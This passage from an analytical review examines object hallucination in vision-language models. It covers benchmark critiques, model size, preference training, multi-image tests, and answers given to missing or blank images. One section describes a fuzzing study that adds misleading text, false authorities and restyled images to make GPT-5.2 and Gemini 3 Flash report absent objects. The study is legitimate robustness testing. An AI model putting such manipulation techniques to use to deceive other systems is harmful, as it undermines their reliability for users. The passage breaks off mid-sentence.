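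For companions and look-alikes, the model answers the same question about the original image and the edited one. The right answer is "yes" for one and "no" for the other, and the model gets credit only if it answers both correctly. Always answering "yes" would score zero, and guessing at random would score 25%.

The table shows how the share of correct pairs changed with each change to a model, in percentage points.

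| Model | Change | Companions | Look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | language model from 7 to 13 billion parameters | +1.5 | 0.0 |
| BLIP-2 | language model from 3 to 11 billion | +1.3 | −12.3 |
| InstructBLIP | language model from 3 to 11 billion | +14.8 | +11.6 |
| LLaVA-1.3-7B | CLIP from 224 to 336 pixels | +1.8 | +3.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | CLIP from 224 to 336 pixels | +1.2 | +3.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaMA replaced with Vicuna | +2.2 | +1.4 |
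| mPLUG-Owl | full fine-tuning added after pretraining | +20.4 | +15.6 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | new encoder and new language model | +6.5 | +13.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | upgrade to LLaVA-1.6-7B | +26.0 | +24.1 |

He and colleagues conclude that a larger language model has only a limited effect, that sharper images mainly reduce look-alike errors, and that better visual input helps most when combined with better training.

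### How well the conclusions hold up

The published percentages imply about 338 companion pairs and 174 look-alike pairs. LLaVA-1.6's 1.5-point gain from a larger language model and the 3-point gains from a higher-resolution CLIP each amount to about five pairs. The standard error of a difference between two models is roughly 4 points for companions and 5 for look-alikes, so all of these gains could be due to chance.

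The effect of size looks inconsistent rather than limited. InstructBLIP's gain of 14.8 points is about five standard errors, while BLIP-2 got worse at look-alikes with the same increase in size. The smaller InstructBLIP got only 9.2% of the companion pairs right, far below what guessing would achieve, so it must usually have given the same answer to both images. A larger language model may have stopped this without improving the model's perception much. Results from other tests of InstructBLIP are also mixed. Zhai and colleagues found a clear gain on POPE's popular set from 7 to 13 billion parameters, but *NoLan* reports nearly identical F1 scores for the two sizes, 78.36% and 78.35%.

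The size comparison by He and colleagues leaves out LLaVA-1.5, although their other results include both sizes. The 13-billion-parameter version scored 6 points lower than the 7-billion one on companions and 12 points lower on look-alikes. I wouldn't read much into this, because the larger model's figures can't all be right. It reportedly answered both questions correctly in 31.2% of pairs and gave the same answer twice in 71.1%, which adds up to more than 100%. Several other percentages, including both scores for LLaVA-1.5 with the 224-pixel CLIP, don't match any whole number of pairs. Perhaps some models answered a slightly different set of questions.

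The conclusions about training have a similar problem. He et al. say that better training of the language model plays a critical role, but replacing LLaMA with Vicuna helped about as little as changing the model's size, which they say had a limited effect. The mPLUG-Owl result is stronger evidence because the architecture stayed the same. But the version that was only pretrained got 6.8% of the companion pairs right, so fine-tuning may mainly have taught the model how to answer such questions.

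Other comparisons involve several changes at once. He and colleagues list the step from BLIP-2 to InstructBLIP under vision encoders, although both models use the same type of encoder and differ in training and connector. They recommend building deeper networks because GLM-4.5 ranked first, but it differs from the other models in much more than depth.

The score for unanswerable questions measures how uncertain a model's answers sound, not whether they are accurate. Six language models rate each answer's uncertainty from 0 to 1, and the score is the sum of the 100 ratings. A model that replied "I'm not sure" to everything would score close to 100, while a firm and correct reply that the photograph doesn't show the owner's name might be rated zero. MiniGPT-4 scored 45.2 on these questions, ahead of GPT-5's 38.6, but got only 26.4% of the image pairs right, about what guessing would achieve.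 The questions also aren't about whether an object is present, so the score is weak evidence about object hallucination.

### From LLaVA-1.5 to LLaVA-1.6

The upgrade to LLaVA-1.6 (also called LLaVA-NeXT) produced gains far too large to be due to chance. Language model size can't be the reason, because the 7-billion-parameter versions before and after the upgrade use the same language model, Vicuna.

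The LLaVA (2024) release announcement describes several other changes. Tiling quadrupled the maximum number of input pixels. The developers trained the whole model, including the vision encoder, which LLaVA-1.5 had kept frozen. They also changed the training data, adding answers written by GPT-4V, 15,000 examples based on real users' requests, and more documents and charts. The instruction data grew only from 665,000 to 760,000 examples, so any benefit from the data came mostly from its content.

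The evidence on resolution suggests that the extra pixels were not the main cause of the 26- and 24-point gains. Moving from 224 to 336 pixels had added only 1 to 3 points on CoSimUE. If the next increase in resolution added a similar amount, training would account for most of the gains. Testing LLaVA-1.6's training data at LLaVA-1.5's resolution would settle the question, but He and colleagues didn't do this.

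The same upgrade made almost no difference on POPE. The 13-billion-parameter version went from 85.9% to 86.2%, and even the 34-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.6 reached only 87.7%. Later tests by LLaVA (2024) varied language model size and tiling while keeping the recipe the same. POPE F1 rose from 85.1% at 0.5 billion parameters to 86.9% at 1.8 billion, then only to 87.3% at 14 billion. Allowing up to 36 tiles instead of 4, with twice as many visual tokens, changed F1 by between −0.8 and +1.0 points, depending on the language model.

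A change in answering habits could explain why CoSimUE shows such a large gain and POPE almost none. Half of CoSimUE's correct answers are "no", so the share of those questions that a model wrongly answers with "yes" is

$$\text{wrong "yes" rate} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \text{yes-rate} - \text{accuracy}$$

provided that every answer is "yes" or "no". This gives about 69% for LLaVA-1.5-13B and 32% for LLaVA-1.6-13B. Both models almost always said "yes" when that was correct.

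LLaVA-1.5 is much less biased toward answering "yes" on POPE. This may be partly because the prompts differ. LLaVA's developers run POPE with an added instruction to answer in a single word or phrase, which LLaVA-1.5 was trained to follow. He et al. describe no such instruction for CoSimUE. If LLaVA-1.5 needs that instruction to answer carefully and LLaVA-1.6 doesn't, CoSimUE would show a large improvement that POPE doesn't. CoSimUE's questions may also be harder.

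### Why LLaVA-1.6 ranks above Claude

CoSimUE ranks LLaVA-1.6-13B ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a proprietary model from 2025. The table shows selected models, with values in percent except in the last column. The middle columns are calculated from the published accuracy and yes-rate.

| Model | Correct pairs | Wrong "yes" rate | "Yes" when correct | Uncertainty score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 85.4 | 9.3 | 94.2 | 48.7 |
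| Qwen3-VL | 77.7 | 17.5 | 94.4 | 44.9 |
| Grok 4 | 73.4 | 19.5 | 90.8 | 58.6 |
| GPT-5 | 72.7 | 19.8 | 91.1 | 38.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.4 | 28.5 | 95.1 | 54.3 |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 65.6 | 32.4 | 97.7 | 60.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.2 | 28.9 | 86.7 | 70.0 |
| Qwen-VL | 58.0 | 18.8 | 68.8 | 4.5 |

LLaVA-1.6 ranks above Claude, even though it wrongly answered "yes" slightly more often, because Claude more often failed to say "yes" when that was correct. The ranking therefore doesn't show that Claude is worse on object hallucination in the strict sense. Claude also had the highest uncertainty score of any model, and some of its caution may have carried over to questions that had an answer.

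The gap between the two models is 28 pairs out of 512, or a little under two standard errors. LLaVA had further advantages, because its training data includes many COCO images and short yes/no answers. He et al. also limited every reply to 512 tokens, which could have cut off models that reason at length before answering.

The top two models in the ranking, GLM-4.5 and Qwen3-VL, come from families with openly available weights, and He and colleagues list no sizes for them or for the proprietary models. The ranking therefore doesn't support the idea that proprietary models are ahead because they are larger.

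### The same model with and without preference training

Comparing a model before and after extra training avoids most of these problems. In preference training, the model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt about the same image, where one answer is more faithful to the image than the other. Most such work on hallucination uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

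Here $y_w$ is the better answer and $y_l$ is the worse one. $\pi$ is the probability the model gives an answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability a frozen copy of the model gives it. The constant $\beta$ controls how far the model can move away from that copy. The loss falls as the better answer becomes more likely relative to the worse one.

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (2025) introduced OPA-DPO, in which GPT-4V corrects the model's own answers and the model trains on the corrections before DPO begins. *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (Nam and Jeong, 2026) introduced ViPSy, which generates new pictures from the model's captions and finds the objects that appear in both the original and the new pictures. The model uses these objects as hints when it writes candidate answers, and another model picks the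 best and worst. *P²-DPO* (2026) gets its better answers by showing the model an enlarged crop of the relevant region, and its worse ones by erasing part of the image or adding noise.

The next table compares the effect of preference training with the effect of a larger language model. Lower scores are better. Object HalBench applies CHAIR to 300 descriptions, and AMBER uses 1,004 images with detailed annotations. The average in the third row covers five hallucination scores from these two tests.

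| Model and score | Smaller model | Larger model | Smaller model after preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (7B and 13B), Object HalBench CHAIR-s | 55.7 | 51.0 | 13.0 (OPA-DPO) |
| LLaVA-1.5 (7B and 13B), AMBER answers with a hallucination | 34.7 | 31.8 | 11.6 (OPA-DPO) |
| LLaVA-1.5 (7B and 13B), average of five scores | 25.2 | 21.0 | 3.7 (ViPSy) |
| Qwen2.5-VL (3B and 7B), AMBER answers with a hallucination | 39.1 | 29.0 | 38.2 (*P²-DPO*) |

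For LLaVA-1.5, preference training lowered hallucination scores many times more than nearly doubling the model's size did. After OPA-DPO, the 13-billion-parameter model had a CHAIR-s of 16.3%, slightly higher than the 7-billion-parameter model's. In *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* (2025), another form of preference training roughly halved hallucination on MMHal-Bench at both sizes.

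OPA-DPO also made the model less likely to report objects. Coverage on AMBER fell from 51.6% to 47.9%. On POPE's adversarial set, the published accuracy and precision imply that the share of absent objects it said were present fell from 10% to 3%, but the share of present objects it recognized also fell, from 80% to 68%. Without OPA-DPO, the larger model said 8.5% of absent objects were present, slightly fewer than the smaller model, and it didn't miss more of the present ones.

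### How much of the gain comes from naming fewer objects

Lee (2026), in *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, measured how much of the improvement comes from naming fewer objects. Lee made the original LLaVA-1.5-7B stop earlier by raising the score of the marker that ends an answer, until the model's coverage matched that of a preference-trained version. Any remaining difference in CHAIR-i can't be due to lower coverage. The results below are for 500 COCO images.

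| Version of LLaVA-1.5-7B | CHAIR-i | Coverage | Kinds of object per caption | Words per caption | CHAIR-i gain at equal coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.4% | 80.5% | 3.2 | 90 | – |
| RLAIF-V | 3.4% | 68.4% | 2.2 | 93 | 4.3 points |
| CHAIR-DPO | 3.9% | 65.1% | 2.1 | 78 | 2.4 points |
| CSR | 5.5% | 66.0% | 2.2 | 75 | 1.3 points |
| HA-DPO | 12.1% | 76.2% | 2.8 | 84 | none measurable |

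Stopping early reproduced 61% of the CHAIR-i gain for RLAIF-V, 77% for CHAIR-DPO and 86% for CSR. On a second set of 500 images, the shares were 58%, 61% and 74%. *RLAIF-V* (2024) reported an 80.7% relative reduction in object hallucination for LLaVA-1.5, but much of that reduction may come from the model naming fewer objects.

Comparing captions of equal length would not have revealed this. RLAIF-V's captions are slightly longer than the original model's but name one fewer kind of object. When Lee made RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR write longer captions, the models recovered only 2% to 9% of the lost coverage, and about 95% of the objects they added were repeats. The original model's captions named about half of the objects that each of these models missed in the same images, so the visual information was often available.

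Comparing preference training with model size is also fairer at equal coverage. On AMBER, the share of mentioned objects that were invented fell by 0.9 points when LLaVA-1.5 grew from 7 to 13 billion parameters, with nearly the same coverage. Nam and Jeong measured a fall of 2.0 points for the same change. At equal coverage, Lee measured gains on AMBER of 3.6 points for RLAIF-V, 1.6 for CHAIR-DPO and about zero for CSR and HA-DPO. The best preference training still reduces hallucination more than the larger model does, but by a much smaller margin than in the raw scores.

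Other ways of reducing hallucination have the same side effect. *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* (Fazli, Mansouri et al., 2026) tested six methods that change only how a model generates its answer, and found that lower hallucination often came with less informative answers. In *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), captions rewarded with a single overall score became shorter and omitted more facts.

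Better training data can avoid this trade-off. Training LLaVA-1.5-7B on OPA-DPO's 4,800 examples, before DPO, cut its CHAIR-s on Object HalBench from 55.7% to 28.0%. On AMBER, the share of mentioned objects that were invented fell from 7.7% to 5.6%, while coverage rose from 51.6% to 52.8%. The 13-billion-parameter model improved in the same way. Zhai and colleagues found that doubling LLaVA's original instruction data increased hallucination, so a few thousand examples based on the model's own mistakes evidently helped more.

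### Smaller gains on newer models

Preference training helps newer models much less than older ones. ViPSy lowered the average of the five hallucination scores from 25.2 to 3.7 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, but only from 9.5 to 8.2 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 8.7 to 6.8 for InternVL3.5-8B. The newer models probably had less to gain because their developers had already trained them on better data and on preferences.

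Before ViPSy, those two newer models already scored far better than LLaVA-1.5-13B, which averaged 21.0. A larger language model can't explain that advantage, since both newer models are smaller. Better encoders, higher resolution and better training could all have contributed. LLaVA-1.5-7B with ViPSy scored better still, which would make a 2023 model more reliable than its successors. That is hard to believe without coverage figures, which Nam and Jeong's main comparison omits.

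In the P²-DPO experiments with Qwen2.5-VL, increasing model size reduced hallucination on AMBER more than preference training did. Going from 3 to 7 billion parameters cut the share of answers with a hallucination by 10.1 points, while preference training cut it by 0.9 points for the smaller model and 4.1 for the larger. On POPE, however, the larger model had a slightly lower average F1 (86.9% against 88.0%).

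Further training can also make a newer model worse. In *Ground What You See* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 84.4% on POPE before further training, 82.2% after ordinary fine-tuning and 83.6% after standard reinforcement learning. A method that also rewarded good captions raised the score to 88.7%. These scores for one model span 6.5 points, much more than the 0.4 points gained by going from 7 to 32 billion parameters in *InternVL3.5*.

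## Do the strongest proprietary assistants still report objects that are not there?

The strongest assistants of 2025 still reported absent objects. For example, Gemini 3 Pro reported a nonexistent teddy bear in a photograph of friends on a bed with pizza. GPT-5 got 11% of the questions closest to object hallucination wrong in one 2026 test and 14% in another, though some of those errors were probably omissions. Neither test covers the newest assistants, and neither can show whether the error rate falls as models get larger.

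GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, was among the best models of late 2023 and one of only two to score above chance in *Eyes Wide Shut?*. Its successor, GPT-4o, still reported 11% to 19% of the absent objects as present in Sun and colleagues' tests.

POPE can no longer distinguish between strong assistants, because small open models score close to the highest score its wrong labels allow. Researchers now use harder tests, such as CoSimUE, which uses pairs of original and edited photographs. Other tests present several images at once or are designed to confuse the model.

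### Questions about several images

Min, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Multi-Image Object Hallucination Benchmark*, tested 29 models on 3,484 questions about sets of images. The four tasks in the benchmark, MIOH, cover whether an object is present, how many there are, what attributes it has (such as a red scarf) and where it is relative to something else. Some questions are about the whole set, such as whether any image contains a zebra. For others, the model must compare two images or pick out the one that fits a description.

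Every question is multiple choice, with "None of the above" among the options. A wrong answer can mean that the model reported an absent object, missed a present one, miscounted or chose the wrong image.

The average score was 36.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 64.4% and GPT-5 second with 63.1%, while the best open model, Qwen2-VL-7B, scored 49.1%. These overall scores are a weak measure of object hallucination because they weight the four tasks equally. GPT-5 scored 78.4% on existence but 49.1% on counting. Gemini scored slightly lower on existence, at 75.4%, and came first overall because it counted better.

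Min and colleagues made the questions harder in three ways:

- Hard negatives use images in which the object is absent but likely. They chose images containing its usual companions, or images that CLIP rates as a good match for the object's name. One question asks about a keyboard in office-like scenes that don't have one.
- Hard positives use objects that are present but small, partly hidden or difficult for CLIP to recognize, such as a bench behind someone with an umbrella.
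- The third kind raises the number of images to eight.

The table gives accuracy on the existence questions, in percent.

| Model | Easy | Hard negatives | Hard positives | Eight images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | about 91 | 88.6 | 78.4 | 55.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | about 83 | 81.5 | 80.7 | 56.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 87.3 | 75.5 | 76.4 | 30.7 |
| Average of 29 models | 62.4 | 51.9 | 51.5 | 30.0 |

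The hard negatives, which are the questions closest to object hallucination, barely affected the two proprietary models. Compared with the easy questions, GPT-5 lost about 3 points and Gemini about 1.5, while Qwen2-VL-7B lost 12. There were probably about 200 hard negatives, judging by the scores, which gives each score a standard error of 2 to 3 points, so the two small drops could be due to chance. This is modest evidence that the language prior misleads these assistants less than it does a typical open model.

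GPT-5 answered 11.4% of the hard negatives incorrectly. It hallucinated on at most that share, since some of the errors may be of other kinds. It leads small open models, but not by a huge margin. LLaVA-OneVision, an open model with 7 billion parameters, scored 78.0% on the same questions, close to Gemini's 81.5%.

GPT-5 had more trouble with objects that were present but hard to see. Most of those errors are probably omissions, as in Sun and colleagues' tests of small objects.

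### Why more images cause more errors

Both proprietary models got only a little over half of the existence questions right with eight images. One possible reason is that errors add up, as they do in long captions. If errors were independent, a model that wrongly accepts an absent object in 5% of single images would make at least one such error in about 34% of sets of eight.

To test this, Min and colleagues asked about the same images in two ways. In one version, the model received all the images together and was asked whether any contained the object. In the other, it answered a separate question about each image, and a program combined the answers. The second version was more accurate for every model in the comparison, even though errors on single images can add up there too. Processing the images together therefore causes errors beyond those the models make on single images.

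Min and colleagues describe this as multi-image input amplifying hallucination. But the comparison measures accuracy, so the extra errors could be missed objects rather than invented ones. The result still suggests that asking about photographs one at a time is safer than uploading them together.

### Does MIOH show that size doesn't help?

Min and colleagues found that larger models did somewhat better on easy questions, but that size had almost no correlation with robustness. They conclude that adding parameters alone does not make a model more resistant to object hallucination.

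This conclusion is doubtful because it relies on measuring robustness as the drop in accuracy from easy to hard questions. On existence questions, Qwen2-VL-2B fell only from 58.3% to 53.5% when the negatives became hard, while the 7-billion-parameter version fell from 87.3% to 75.5%. By this measure the smaller model is more robust, although it made almost twice as many errors on the hard questions.

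Accuracy on the hard negatives shows a different pattern. The next table compares the smallest and largest versions of each open model family tested.

| Family | Parameters (billions) | Smallest, accuracy (%) | Largest, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 2 and 7 | 53.5 | 75.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 3 and 7 | 62.5 | 76.0 |
| LLaVA-Interleave | 0.5 and 7 | 31.5 | 44.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.5 and 7 | 23.5 | 78.0 |
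| InternVL3.5 | 1 and 8 | 41.0 | 55.5 |
| Ovis2.5 | 2 and 9 | 23.5 | 23.0 |

The larger model was clearly ahead in five of the six families. Part of this lead may come from better understanding of multiple-choice questions about several images rather than better perception. Scores also don't always rise with size, as the 4-billion-parameter InternVL3.5 scored 71.0%, well above the 8-billion-parameter version.

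None of the open models has more than about 9 billion parameters, so any evidence from MIOH about larger models depends on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose sizes Min and colleagues had to estimate.

### GPT-5 and Gemini in small and large versions

A second study, *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026), allows a comparison within the proprietary families. It tested five GPT-5 models, four Gemini models and many open ones. Fuzzing is a software-testing method in which a program alters inputs until it finds some that cause failures. The researchers first asked all the models unaltered questions.

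Only about 200 of the 2,170 questions concern whether an object exists. The others include unanswerable questions and questions about colours and the sources of scientific diagrams, so a model's overall score isn't an object hallucination rate.

The table gives three scores for the existence questions, all in percent, where lower is better. The first is the share of answers judged wrong. For the other two, a program splits each answer into separate claims and checks them. A GPT model does both steps for the second score, while the third relies mainly on rules and a smaller language model.

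| Model | Answers judged wrong | Claims judged wrong (GPT) | Claims judged wrong (rules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 22.5 | 32.7 | 47.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20.0 | 29.8 | 41.8 |
| GPT-5 | 14.0 | 31.5 | 40.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0 | 30.4 | 43.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 14.5 | 30.6 | 37.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.0 | 29.3 | 42.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.0 | 30.0 | 40.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21.5 | 27.2 | 36.2 |
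| Gemini 3 Pro | 22.0 | 32.4 | 50.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 9.5 | 25.1 | 52.7 |

GPT-5 is 8.5 points better than GPT-5-nano, its smallest version, on the first score. With 200 questions, that is about 2.2 standard errors, so the difference is probably real. On the second score, the gap is only about 1 point. Gemini's cheaper, faster Flash version and its Pro version hardly differ on the first score in either generation, but Gemini 3 Flash is ahead of Gemini 3 Pro on the other two scores.

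The open Qwen2.5-VL-7B has the best first score in the table and the worst third score. Either its answers contain many unsupported details that the first score misses, or the third score counts harmless statements as errors. The study also reports two different values for this model's first score, 9.5% and 3.0%, on what should be the same test.

### What the existence scores measure

A program produces the first score by comparing each answer with a list of wrong answers that annotators prepared for the question. If the right answer is "yes", "no" is on that list, so the score includes omissions. It can also miss hallucinations, since an invented object may not be on the list.

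The claim scores can also penalize details about an object that is present. When asked about a picture of a bluebird in flight, Gemini 3 Pro called it a male Eastern Bluebird and mentioned its rusty-orange chest. The second score marked this answer as entirely hallucinated because those details weren't clearly visible. The bird was in the picture, so this is at most an attribute error.

Zhou and colleagues compared their scores with human judgements using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The first score reached 0.48, the second 0.29 and the third 0.34. These values cover all kinds of questions. The first score found 90.5% of the answers that people considered hallucinated, but its published F1 of 0.683 implies a precision of

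$$\frac{0.683 \times 0.905}{2 \times 0.905 - 0.683} \approx 55\%$$

People disagreed with nearly half of its positive verdicts, so GPT-5's true hallucination rate on these questions may be lower than 14%.

A fourth score, in which a GPT model rates the severity of the hallucination from 0 to 10, agreed best with people (0.55), but Zhou and colleagues give it for only five models. On the existence questions, the scores, rescaled to 100, were 16.3 for Gemini 3 Flash, 18.1 for Gemini 3 Pro and 16.8 for LLaVA-1.6 with 34 billion parameters, a much older open model. It would be surprising if Gemini 3 were no better than LLaVA-1.6 at recognizing objects, so these 200 questions may distinguish models poorly.

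Among models of known size, the larger ones were not clearly more accurate either. LLaVA-1.6 was judged wrong on 23.0% of answers at 7 billion parameters and 22.5% at 13 billion. InternVL3.5 was judged wrong on 25.0% at 8 billion, 28.5% at 14 billion and 22.5% at 38 billion. If the test can't detect a benefit from more than quadrupling a model's size, the near-identical results for Gemini Flash and Pro are weak evidence about the effect of size.

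### What happens when a program searches for failures

In the second part of their study, Zhou and colleagues altered the questions and images to cause as many errors as possible. They added irrelevant sentences to the text, complicated its grammar, cited false authorities, or mentioned a misleading possibility and then denied it. They also added stickers to the images, changed their style, or surrounded them with other images. On average, the altered prompts were about 17 times as long as the originals.

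A program then looked for the most damaging combination of changes for each type of question:

1. It created 1,024 combinations and tried each on four questions.
2. It ran further trials, favouring combinations that had caused many errors or that it had rarely tried.
3. It tested the three most promising combinations on a fifth of the questions of that type and kept the worst one for the main test.

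In the second step, the program chose the combination $i$ with the highest value of

$$\hat{\mu}_i + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln(t+1)}{n_i}}$$

Here $\hat{\mu}_i$ is the average hallucination score the combination has caused so far, $n_i$ is the number of times the program has tried it, $t$ is the number of search steps so far and $c$ controls how much the program explores.

The search raised the share of answers judged wrong on existence questions from 14.5% to 58.0% for GPT-5.2 and from 21.5% to 68.5% for Gemini 3 Flash. A simpler search, which repeatedly changed one combination and kept any improvement, produced 51.0% and 76.5%, respectively. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash correctly said that a picture contained no car, but reported one after the program restyled the image and added a misleading suggestion to the question.

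The program kept changes because they caused errors, and ordinary users don't search for ways to confuse an assistant, so these error rates don't measure how often the models fail on normal photographs. The results show that someone can make the models fail, which matters when that person has a reason to deceive them.

Some of the added errors may not be hallucinations in the strict sense. Changing an image's style can hide an object or create something that looks like one, so the original answer may no longer be right. The altered prompts also seem to have made GPT-5.2 more cautious. On unanswerable questions, where the right response is to decline, its errors fell from 85.5% to 22.5%. If the same caution led it to deny objects that were present, part of the increase in errors on existence questions would be omissions. Gemini 3 Flash showed no such improvement on unanswerable questions,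 so this explanation fits that model less well.

### The newest assistants

Min and colleagues tested proprietary models as recent as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Zhou and colleagues tested ones as recent as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Neither study included Gemini 4, GPT-6.2 Astra or any Claude model, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. The measurements described here therefore apply to earlier models.

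Such tests go out of date quickly. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists documents for Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.7 Flash, 3.8 Flash and 4 Argon, dated between July and October 2026. One of them, *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, warns that the model may have general limitations "such as hallucinations", which could mean false facts in text as well as invented objects in images.

A score for factual errors in text can't replace a test with images, because a model may be reliable at one and not the other. The GDELT Project, which monitors news media, reported that Gemini 2.5 invented numerous visual elements when asked to catalogue what a video showed. The project still saw these errors after it switched to the Pro version and medium image resolution, but had not seen such errors when the same generation of models worked with text. This is one user's experience with video, so it doesn't show how common the problem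 is.

### What undisclosed sizes allow one to infer

The names GPT-5-nano, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 suggest an order of size, but OpenAI doesn't publish their parameter counts or describe their vision encoders. The versions may also differ in image resolution, training and how long they reason before answering. GPT-5's advantage over GPT-5-nano is consistent with scale reducing object hallucination, but any of these other differences could explain it.

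Google describes the Gemini 2.5 models as sparse mixtures of experts, so each has two sizes, the total number of parameters and the smaller number it uses for each token. A chart that plots hallucination against an outsider's estimate of size may therefore mix up the two.

Newer models aren't necessarily larger, either. In Nam and Jeong's tests, the open models Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B hallucinated far less than LLaVA-1.5-13B, an older and larger open model. If GPT-6.2 Astra turned out to invent fewer objects than GPT-5, the improvement could come entirely from better training.

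Comparing successive versions can show whether the problem is shrinking, even if it can't show why. In Zhou and colleagues' ordinary test, the share of existence answers judged wrong was 14.0% for GPT-5, 16.0% for GPT-5.1 and 14.5% for GPT-5.2. It was 23.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 22.0% for Gemini 3 Pro. Zhou and colleagues argue that newer models' emphasis on reasoning may have made them less faithful to the image, partly because GPT-5.2 did worse than its predecessors on the full set of 2,170 questions. But that difference is less than 2 points, or about 1.4 standard errors, and accuracy on the existence questions shows no clear decline.

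There is no clear improvement either, but the test could easily have missed one. With 200 questions, a fall in the error rate from 14% to 9% would be only about 1.6 standard errors, even though the model would be making over a third fewer mistakes. Wrong labels and harmless answers judged as errors would also hide progress, since they would add to every version's error rate however good the model became. CEDI's interviews don't show whether newer versions are better, because the newer model they covered, GPT-5.4 mini, did worse than GPT-4o but is a small version. To measure a trend, researchers would need to give successive full-size versions the same few thousand questions about absent objects, with labels that people have checked.

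## What do larger models do when the image is blank or missing?

Larger models do not reliably give fewer fabricated answers when there is nothing to see. As size increased, the share of fabricated answers about a black image fell slightly in one model family and rose from 46% to 76% in another. Training a model to decline has a much larger effect than size does, though it can also make the model decline questions it could answer.

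A blank or missing image is a useful limiting case because neither higher resolution nor a stronger encoder can supply the answer. According to the perception account, models invent objects when their visual tokens are too unclear. Here the tokens are empty or absent, so this case tests only whether the model answers that it can't tell or describes what such pictures usually show.

### Questions about pictures that nobody sent

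Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, wrote 200 questions about pictures, ten in each of 20 categories such as chest X-rays, handwriting and birds, and sent them to models without the pictures. When asked for a license plate number, Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas plate, BYR 3342. When asked what tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

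On average, the leading models of the time gave confident descriptions like these in over 60% of cases. When the prompt also told them to base their statements on the visual evidence, a common instruction in model testing, most gave them in 90% to 100% of cases. The models pointed out the missing image more often in the companies' chat apps than through the programming interface. Adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" removed the chat apps' advantage, so the behaviour depends partly on the software and prompt around the model.

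Asadi and colleagues call these answers mirages and distinguish them from hallucinations. A hallucinating model adds false details to a real input, such as a knife that isn't in the kitchen photograph it was given. In a mirage, the model treats a nonexistent input as real and bases the rest of the conversation on it. A mirage can be correct if it happens to match the picture the user meant to send. In the strict sense, object hallucination includes reporting a chair in a black image but not describing an image that doesn't exist.

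GPT-5 judged the answers from their text alone. Any answer that didn't mention a missing image or express uncertainty counted as a mirage. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, had people check a version of this judge that used GPT-4o mini. The judge caught 96% of the mirages that people found, but people agreed with only 48% of the mirage labels it gave. False labels are probably less of a problem in the original test, because Ahmed and colleagues also showed models wrong images, and a judge that reads only the text can't tell when an answer correctly describes a wrong image.

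### Benchmark scores without the images

Asadi and colleagues also removed the images and videos from six standard benchmarks. The four models they tested kept 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy on average.

Some of that is luck. On MicroVQA, a microscopy test, GPT-5.1 answered 43.8% of the questions correctly without images and 61.5% with them, so it kept 71% of its accuracy. But random choice among five options would score 20%. Measured from that floor, it kept

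$$\frac{43.8 - 20}{61.5 - 20} \approx 57\%$$

Asadi and colleagues state that every model's score without images was larger than its gain from adding them. Their own counts for Gemini 3 Pro are inconsistent with this on two benchmarks. On MicroVQA, for example, the model scored 32.1% without images and 68.8% with them, a gain of 36.7 points. The counts may come from a separate run.

A model doesn't have to be large to answer questions without the image. Asadi and colleagues trained a language model with 3 billion parameters and no image input on 100,000 questions and answers about chest X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat every leading vision-language model they tested, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Since its answers were often right, the result is better evidence about the benchmark than about invented objects.

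GPT-5.1's accuracy fell in most categories when the prompt said there was no image and asked for its best guess. Asadi and colleagues infer that the model works differently when it proceeds as if an image were present. In response, *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of mirage. In the first, the wording of the question is enough to suggest an answer. In the second, the model forms something like a false picture internally, which removing textual clues from the data would not prevent.

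Ben-Levi and colleagues offer the two kinds as a hypothesis. Their evidence comes from probes on the internal vectors of Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B while an image was present. They labelled a response "mirage-like" if it barely changed when they removed the image. Probes that compared matched pairs of responses were 96% to 97% accurate on a radiology test whose questions contain few clues to the answers, but only 71% to 76% accurate on a medical test with more informative text. The labels are uncertain, because a response can also stay the same when the image matches what the text suggests.

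### Three measurements on a black image

None of these experiments compares model sizes systematically, but *To See or To Please* (Hong and Quan, 2026) does. Hong and Quan asked each of nine open models 1,000 questions, first with the original photograph and then with a black image of the same size. 350 of the questions came from POPE, and the rest concerned positions, numbers and outside knowledge.

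For each of the 9,000 pairs of model and question, they made three measurements in order:

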